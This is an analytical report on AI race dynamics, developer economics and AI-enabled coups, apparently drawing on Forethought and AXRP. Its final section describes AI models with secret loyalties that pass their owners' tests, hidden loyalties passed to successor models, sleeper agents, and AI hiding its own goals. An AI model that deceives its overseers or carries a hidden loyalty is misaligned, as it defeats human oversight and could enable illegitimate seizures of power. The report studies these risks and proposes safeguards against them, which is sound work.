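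The threshold for c is (0.5 − q)(A − B), which is 2 in this example. Countries are more likely to escape the dilemma if winning is worth less, if cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, or if both believe the danger is greater. But a greater danger never makes it worthwhile to hold back alone, because in this model one reckless country exposes both to the full danger. Abraham and colleagues accept that choices could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

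In a second version of the game, AGI might arrive in any round, and until then the countries earn ordinary returns from better AI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C a country's return when both hold back, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace at the start, holding back is stable when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − q)(A − B) − c) < C − F

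Using the table's numbers, with c at 1 and a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive, holding back has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If that chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder for countries that think AGI is close. If countries can change their pace over time, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

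The size of A − B depends on how long a lead lasts. If the follower can have an equivalent system within months, B is close to A and there is little reason to take risks to be first. If Sytsma's feedbacks dominate, B is a small fraction of A. Good evidence that AI spreads quickly would therefore reduce the pressure to race, if both governments believed it.

### Rival teams and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

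Suppose that capability can be anything from 0 to 1 and that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity, e, of 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety work to stay ahead. Countries in the RAND game also need information about each other to cooperate, but it is a different kind of information. Abraham and colleagues want countries to verify how carefully the other is proceeding, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about teams knowing how close the other is to success. Inspectors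 could in principle report on safety work and keep test results secret, though the same visit would probably reveal both.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins, and works out how teams would behave if that were true. It therefore offers no evidence that a lead lasts. Its model is still useful here because a team could be a company or a country.

### How often the leader changes

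There are now several years of data on how quickly AI developers overtake and copy each other, though AGI might be different. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI took first place with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google overtook it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. Google went ahead again with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March.

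First place changed hands four times in under four months, and Google led twice, for 23 and 14 days. Some of these changes may not be real, because three of the four new leaders won by about one point or less, and the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide. Release dates are also weak evidence of what companies have built but not yet released. Still, there is little sign in this record that being ahead helped a company stay ahead.

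All of these models are American, so the United States kept first place through every change, and its lead lasted much longer than either company's.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag of open-weight models behind the best models is a useful measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread, because anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the lag is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

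Measuring the lag in months may make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that score.

*How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, whether or not they mean to. But some outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger on private tests.

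The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders.

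AISI cautioned that the followers might not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Later results gave this caution some support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives the cyber lag in October 2026 as six to seven months.

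| What the test measured | When | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. Over a longer period, the lag has shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek released a capable open one four months later, although it did not fully catch up. In measurements since then, the followers have stayed behind the frontier, but by less than a year and usually by much less.

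### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose capability, measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every four months. A follower that stays four months behind is then always half as capable as the leader. If the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do 8-hour tasks. A year later the figures are 128 and 64 hours. The ratio is still two to one, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64.

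Sytsma measures gaps as ratios, so by his measure this gap is not growing. If the lag were seven months, the leader would be 3.4 times as capable. If the lag stayed at four months but capability began to double every two months, the leader would be four times as capable. A lead that stays the same in months can therefore become more valuable when progress speeds up.

How much a factor of two matters depends on the task. In a direct contest, such as one side's AI looking for flaws in a network that the other side's AI is defending, the better system might win most of the time. Other tasks have a threshold beyond which a better model adds little, so the follower has the same useful capability four months later. For example, by October 2026, GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind the frontier, could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox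 browser into working attacks. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

A four-month lead in AI can give a software company enough time to find and repair the most serious flaws in its software before others can exploit them, and it is long enough for a developer to sign up customers. But four months is very short for an army, which may need years to buy equipment and train people to use it. For military purposes, the delay in adopting AI may therefore matter more than the gap between rivals' AI.

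### Theft and copying

A theft of weights can wipe out a lead in technology overnight. In the best-known loss of control over weights, somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had started sharing the weights with selected researchers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concludes that developers could not yet protect them against the most capable states. This is evidence that theft is possible, but it is little help in judging how often theft happens, since a successful thief would have every reason to keep quiet.

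There is more public evidence of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is a competitor of these companies, but if its accusations are right, part of the short lag comes from copying, and better defences could lengthen the lag.

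Copying answers has limits, however. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 is weak at cyber attacks. A plausible explanation is that American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, leaving fewer good answers to copy. Followers may therefore lag furthest in the dangerous skills that governments care about most.

In the gap equation, a single theft reduces G once. The leader still has its staff, chips and next model in development, so the gap grows again if f is larger than d. An exception is the theft of a system that can itself do AI research, because the thief could then start the same feedback, as far as its computing power allowed. Continuous copying, by contrast, raises d, which can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

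### Would rivals allow anyone to win?

So far, the followers have tried only to catch up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that followers would also attack the leader. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state close to building superintelligence might dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and that everyone might suffer if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

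"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give that rival a decisive lead. They would begin with spying and then secretly damage training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally strike the data centres physically. Since every major power can do some of this, the paper predicts a stalemate, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The term is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The paper recommends that governments strengthen the stalemate by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

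The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a state that fears superintelligence has to act before it exists, using uncertain intelligence about somebody else's research. Satellites can detect large data centres but not a better training method. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt both that rivals could see the danger clearly enough and that sabotage would reliably stop it (*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, 2025). A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to other data centres.

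Sytsma's results suggest that the timing problem is even worse. Once self-improving AI had made the leader five times richer, even strong controls on its computing prevented the hundredfold gap in only 11.5 percent of cases. Such controls differ from military strikes, but similar logic applies to both. A rival that expects self-improvement has to act early, when it has the least evidence. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could also start the war that the policy aims to prevent, so a government might not believe that its rival would launch one.

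Defenders of the idea can reply that the threat of sabotage can deter a government even if the sabotage might fail. A government might abandon a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars if there is a fair chance of losing it. This argument is persuasive for an open, all-out bid for dominance, but much less so today, when companies release slightly better models every few weeks and no single step looks worth a war.

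### The companies inside each country

All of these arguments except the one in *Racing to the Precipice* treat a country as one actor. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and their companies follow. Sytsma gives each economy a single income, and notes that its distribution depends on who owns and deploys the AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about the choices of states. None of these single-actor arguments can therefore show whether a government, a developer or its shareholders would gain from a lasting lead.

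The simplification also affects their predictions. In Sytsma's model, income turns into hardware at the rate μ, whose upper limit corresponds to spending an extra 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure every year. In a real economy, this doesn't happen automatically. A developer can reinvest only what it earns or raises from investors, while a government has to tax or borrow, and voters may want the money for something else. If most of the gains go to the businesses that use AI, the feedback from income to hardware could be weak even though the country is much richer.

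The invented payoffs in the earlier table can also be applied to a race between two American companies. Each company still gets 10 for being first and 2 for being second, so at the lower cost both accelerate. For the US government, the result is nearly the same whichever company wins, since an American developer has the best model either way. The government bears the danger of the race but gains little from it, unless the rivalry also keeps both companies ahead of China.

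This matches the record on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI and Google took the lead from each other within weeks while the United States kept it throughout. A company with a two-week lead has little power over a government that can buy from its competitor. But the government benefits from the national lead only if it can use whichever model is best at the time, which it doesn't own.

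## How much of the economic gain does a developer keep?

When rival companies overtake each other every few weeks, their customers can bargain over price. A developer that creates a great deal of value may therefore keep little of it, with the rest going to customers, suppliers and governments.

### Nordhaus's estimate

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from their innovations. His estimate covers American businesses outside farming over the half-century after the Second World War.

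Suppose a manufacturer finds a way to make a $100 product for $10 less. It keeps the whole gain if it still charges $100, but only a tenth if competition pushes the price down by $9. Economists can study this split across an economy by checking whether faster productivity growth goes with higher profits or with lower prices. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, derived equations for the extra profits from innovation and estimated them for the whole economy and for major industries. He found that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the benefit, and judged that this share then faded by about 20 percent a year.

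A simplified version of the calculation is:

lifetime share = a × δ / (δ + λ)

Here a is the initial share, λ is the rate at which it fades, and δ is the discount rate, or how much less a benefit counts for each year of waiting. With a = 0.07 and λ = 0.2, a discount rate of about 9 percent reproduces his figure.

AI developers could keep a larger or smaller share than Nordhaus's estimate. A model that does the work of many employees might let its developer charge for much of what they produce, which would raise a, the share it captures at first. But if competitors copied the model within months, that would raise λ, the rate at which the developer's advantage fades. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts with 30 percent of the benefit. If its advantage fades at Nordhaus's rate, it keeps about 9 percent over time. If the advantage lasts only four months on average (a λ of 3), it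 keeps less than 1 percent. A developer that keeps releasing better models can still have a steady income, because it earns a small share of each advance.

Investors have misjudged this share before. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era companies could keep 90 percent of the gains from a large jump in productivity, their value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic kept only 2.2 percent of the value it created, that valuation would imply total benefits of about $68 trillion. Its investors presumably expect it to keep much more.

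### Will a few companies dominate the market?

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why the market for large models might end up with very few sellers. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a company with more customers spends less on training per customer. It can also sell the same model to lawyers, programmers and hospitals. They worry that one company could come to dominate the market, and that a company which also owns data centres or popular software could favour its own model, but they found fierce competition when they wrote.

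Even a market with only two sellers might not be very profitable. Suppose each spends $10 billion on training a model, the models are equally good, and each answer costs one cent to produce. As long as the price is above one cent, either company can win customers by undercutting the other. This can push the price down to one cent, where neither earns back its $10 billion. High profits require a model that is clearly better, customers who find it hard to switch, or a shortage of computing power that stops rivals from serving more people.

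The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. Stanford HAI's 2025 index found that text from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024. Open-weight models are usually only months behind the leading models, which limits what a developer can charge for older abilities. OpenAI priced its GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

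Price cuts and discounts have so far cost Anthropic fairly little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, which still grew by $5.4 billion. Customers spend much more on AI overall, even though they pay less for what older models could do.

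### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI is not a listed company, so its figures come from leaks and presentations to investors. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of around $38.5 billion for 2025, based on audited documents Zitron saw. Revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $21 billion in that title is spending minus revenue, and the rest of the $38.5 billion loss came from outside ordinary operations.

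Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. Under US securities rules, the annual accounts in a prospectus must be audited. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status |
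|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $21 billion | audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion | press reports of an investor presentation |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | audited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | unaudited, from the prospectus |

In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter. It attributed the return to a loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

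Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Most of this is an accounting effect. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the higher value of the shares it owed them as a loss.

These accounts show that customers will pay large sums for a frontier model, but not yet that a developer can earn back what it invests. Either company could probably improve its results for a few months by cutting research, but its competitors would soon have better models.

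### The share that goes to suppliers

Much of a developer's revenue goes to the companies that provide its computing. Mint reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or roughly 57 percent of revenue.

Anthropic has also committed to pay suppliers about $895.4 billion through purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. This includes $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once all the capacity is available, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, which develops the rival model Grok, about $3.1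 billion a month. Three months of these payments would equal more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable. If AI prices fall, Anthropic earns less but owes its suppliers the same. The suppliers also face some risk, because a bankrupt customer cannot pay, but the developer takes the first losses.

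Suppliers also earn money from developers in other ways. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the companies due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately around the time of its public sale.

Only part of what suppliers receive is profit, since a cloud company has to pay for buildings, electricity and chips. The chip maker Nvidia made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in its financial year to January 2025. It had few rivals for its best chips, whereas developers had several close competitors.

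### Gains from using AI rather than inventing it

If developers keep only a small share, most of the gain goes to whoever uses AI well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity and computers. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy, which can take decades. Many scholars had assumed that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

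In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues this happened because American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and because the country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. A century later, Japanese companies took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States stayed ahead because its businesses used computers more widely and its universities trained many more people in computing.

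Under this theory, the developer and the state have different interests. A developer earns most when it has something others cannot easily get, while the country gains most when its companies can use AI cheaply and have staff who know how to use it. A government that protected its leading developer from competition might therefore raise the developer's profits and slow the country's growth. Foreign companies can also buy the same models. Financial Express reports that over 30 percent of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the past year.

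The technologies Ding studied needed many skilled people to adapt them to each industry. AI that could do this work itself might spread much faster and make a large skilled workforce less important. His argument is also about long-run economic growth, so it does not rule out a brief military advantage for whoever is first.

### What the state collects

A government can take a share through corporate income tax, but that tax applies to profits, and developers have made few. It can collect more from people who have become rich from AI. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing stockholders were selling about 23.6 million shares in its public offering at $83 each, for a total of nearly $2 billion. At the top federal rate on long-term capital gains, 23.8 percent, the government could receive up to about $470 million.

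The US government has also started to take a direct stake in the industry. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, and some people want it to own part of the AI developers too. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. President Trump later announced a 25 percent share for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. These payments give the Treasury a reason to want sales that strengthen a rival country.

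General economic growth could bring the government far more than any of these. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for every dollar of national output. If a $100 benefit appeared entirely in American output, the government would receive about $17 and the innovator, on Nordhaus's estimate, about $2.20. The real ratio would be lower, because some benefits never become taxable income and others go to people abroad. Even so, a state may gain more from widespread use of AI than from owning part of a developer.

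US federal revenue depends on people having jobs, because more than four-fifths of it comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, the government would need to tax the owners of AI or the companies that use it. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business.

### The intelligence curse

A state that depended on such taxes might have less reason to care about its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares it to a country that depends on oil. A government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints, while one funded by oil can neglect all of this and still pay its army. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces human labour to have the same effect on companies and governments in every country that relies on it,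 because neither would need people for income.

Oil has not ruined every country that has it. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center, says there is a consensus that strong institutions are needed to prevent the resource curse. But she says that in many studies resource wealth weakens those institutions, because people have less reason to hold a government to account when it does not need to tax them. Norway's example is therefore reassuring only for countries whose institutions can withstand the loss of pressure from taxpayers.

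The comparison also assumes that AI earns large profits for someone the state can tax. An oil field has one owner and cannot be copied. If many companies sell similar models at little more than the cost of running them, the gains go to users and the state has much less profit to tax. But cheap AI would not protect people who had lost their wages, so the danger to citizens could remain even without a rich developer.

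### Income and command

Commercial success gives a developer little say over how a government uses force. According to Fortune (2026), the Department of War announced in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two clashed over military use. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144 percent in the quarter that ended that month, but this growth did not give the company a veto over military operations.

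The state can also threaten a developer's income. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists risks that Anthropic described to investors, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and a return of export controls. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could also attract antitrust action.

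Income and control are also separate inside Anthropic. Its seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters and no right to profits. The shares held mainly by its business partners have a right to profits but normally no votes.

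If an army built its planning around one developer's model and could not quickly replace it, that developer could lose money and still have far more influence over military force than a profitable one. The Department of War is trying to avoid such dependence, and said in the same announcement that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

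## Could a few people, or the AI systems themselves, end up with the advantage?

A developer has influence over an army that cannot easily replace the developer's model, but officers and soldiers still decide whether to obey an order. If robots replaced the soldiers, whoever the robots obeyed would control military force. That could be a president, a general or a chief executive, with or without the legal right to command.

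*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that a small group could seize power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how superintelligence might change the world.

### Why rulers need other people

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two ordinary kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers send troops to seize important buildings and announce a new government. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually fills the courts and the legislature with supporters until nobody can stop him. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

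Both kinds need many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince the army that they have already won. They capture a radio station, claim that the generals support them, and benefit when nobody contradicts them. A few battalions can be enough to carry out a coup. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too.

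Rulers also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power when discontent spread through the country. A government with sufficiently advanced AI might not have to. Robots could replace soldiers and factory workers, and software could replace officials and researchers, so a strike or a mass resignation would do the ruler little harm. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy, and can control robots as capable as soldiers. They accept that today's systems are far from this capable.

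### Loyal machines and exclusive access

An AI system is "loyal" to someone if it is trained to put that person's orders ahead of the law or the rules of the institution that uses it. A head of state could demand such loyalty openly. The US president is already commander-in-chief, and today's military AI follows instructions and relies on its human operators to check that those instructions are legal. If an army trains robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text rules it out.

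A company head has no such authority over an army and would need AI with a secret loyalty. Such a system would appear to serve its owner and pass the owner's tests while working for someone else. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces his research staff with AI that obeys him and orders it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model passes the loyalty on to its successor, and a later one helps design military systems. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger such as a particular date. These are fairly easy to discover, and creating one in a prominent model today would take many people.

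Forethought's remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. They could use it to outmanoeuvre opponents even if no army had deployed robots. The table shows how each risk factor applies to the people most likely to attempt a coup.

| | Company head | Head of state | Senior officer |
|---|---|---|---|
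| AI openly loyal to one leader | Possible inside the company | Easiest route, because the law seems to support it | Possible for the forces under the officer's command |
| Secret loyalty | Main route into the army | Possible but often unnecessary | Needs help from people who train or buy the systems |
| Exclusive access | Comes with the job | Has to be demanded from developers | Possible through clearance for secret cyber tools |

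Each of these risks also increases the others. A president with the only superhuman political adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature. A chief executive with the best research AI could hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools would find.

### Taking power from the state or from the public

If a chief executive gained control of the army through AI systems that were secretly loyal to them, a developer would have captured the state's power, but the company's shareholders and staff would have no more say than anyone else. If a president seized power with openly loyal robots, the state would still own the robots and the data centres, but a few officials would have taken control of them from the public. Knowing whether a company or a government owns the model is therefore not enough to know who benefits from it. Nationalisation would make a coup by a chief executive harder,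 but it could make a coup by a president easier by giving the president exclusive access to the model.

Officials could also take power gradually, without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI, a government could investigate every opponent for minor offences and monitor far more people. Human officials can refuse such work or tell a journalist about it. Forethought is especially worried about AI in institutions that exist to limit a leader's power, such as electoral commissions.

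### From software to physical force

Companies have long made powerful weapons, but Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to use them to take over its own country. He gives two reasons. Manufacturers do not command the soldiers who use the weapons, and armies buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, and a single dominant AI developer could act without conspiring with other companies.

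A developer might build its own army in secret. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its whole workforce, raises trillions of dollars and owns factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones. This route is the least convincing for now, because the company would need vast factories, land and electricity before it could threaten anyone. Having fewer human workers would mean fewer people could reveal the plan, but the government would still see the factories.

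Secretly loyal military systems would let a developer use weapons that the state had already paid for. However, Davidson points out that a general-purpose model would probably help design hundreds of specialised systems rather than control drones directly. The plotter would have to keep control of all of these systems while contractors and military inspectors checked the designs. The company might also be caught later if anyone kept a copy of an old model and a test invented five years afterwards revealed its loyalty. Davidson thinks these hurdles give some reason for hope.

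A president who openly demands loyal robots has neither problem. Davidson suggests that he might need only 10 percent of them to be loyal if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, much as a few battalions can succeed when the rest of the army stays in its barracks. On this evidence, a head of state has a simpler path than a company. Both paths depend on armies deploying large numbers of capable robots, though, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

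### Would competition prevent exclusive access?

Exclusive access to the best models seems unlikely to last, because leading developers have often overtaken each other and open-weight models have followed closely. Forethought, however, expects the number of leading developers to fall as training becomes more expensive and AI takes over more of the research. It also points out that developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Insiders may therefore have a larger lead than public rankings suggest, and those months would matter more if progress sped up.

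Claude Mythos makes one part of the coup argument more plausible than it was in 2025, because a plot that uses it needs fewer skilled people. The model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, so a small group could attempt attacks that once needed a team of experts. They might, for example, shut down communications during a disputed election while allies inside the government claimed emergency powers. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for public release and gave it only to its own staff and selected organisations.

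Mythos is weaker evidence for Forethought's more dramatic scenario, in which plotters hack thousands of autonomous weapons at once, because armies do not yet have such fleets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in cyber skills the same month, so Anthropic did not have a lasting monopoly. As similar models spread, no single group has exclusive access, but more groups can use them to cause disruption. Defenders can use the same models to repair their systems, so the danger is greatest in the months when attackers have access and important institutions do not.

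Two strong developers could provide much of the protection that a larger number would. Davidson suggests that they could test each other's models for secret loyalties, and that one company's AI could control a robot while the other's could shut it down. Having two developers would help much less against a head of state, because a president's opponents might have equally good AI but could not install it on the army's robots.

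### Would staff refuse?

A developer could not tell its staff about a planned coup and expect them to keep quiet. A US president also could not count on soldiers to help with a coup, because they generally believe their duty is to the Constitution. Davidson mentions friction between President Trump and the military over the use of troops against protests.

This protection weakens as AI replaces the people who might refuse. A company head who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty might need help from only a few members of the team that shapes its behaviour, plus access to the tests that another team uses to check it. For now, many more people would be in a position to notice. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research, but the estimate still assumed human supervision. Davidson wants employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and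 to check for themselves that nobody has tampered with the models. He is wary of staff secretly adding their own safeguards, because this closely resembles inserting a secret loyalty.

Fear of losing control of the AI might also deter a company head from attempting a coup. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued that an AI able to hide its loyalty to a chief executive might also be hiding goals of its own. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to it. Davidson replied that a developer can train a model to deceive outside inspectors much more easily than a model can learn, unaided, to deceive its developer. The developer could therefore have good evidence that the model was obedient. But he accepted that a company worried about losing control would hesitate to deploy its AI throughout the armed forces, which a coup would require.

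Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He thought a few companies were likely to develop superintelligence and that their leaders would probably use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that any of them would go as far as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested odds of about 40 percent for each of these two steps, which multiply to 16 percent, and then wondered whether to add the risk from a president.

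### Safeguards and their costs

Forethought recommends safeguards for both developers and governments. Most of them spread knowledge or control among more people, which has costs.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share strong AI with auditors, legislators and other trusted groups | Exclusive access | More people who could misuse or leak it |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Hidden control by a developer | Outsiders see valuable training data and code |
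| Buy military AI from several independent developers | One developer controlling the whole army | Extra expense, and some systems weaker than the best |
| Divide command of robots among several officers | One person ordering a coup | Slower decisions in war |
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Open loyalty to a leader | Refusals of legitimate work, and disputes over what the law means |

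How widely AI should be shared depends on what it can do. Forethought would make tools for planning and strategy widely available, give cyber tools first to people who defend important systems, and keep weapons research secret but overseen by several government bodies. Someone would still have to choose which groups to trust, and a president who controlled that choice could favour his own supporters.

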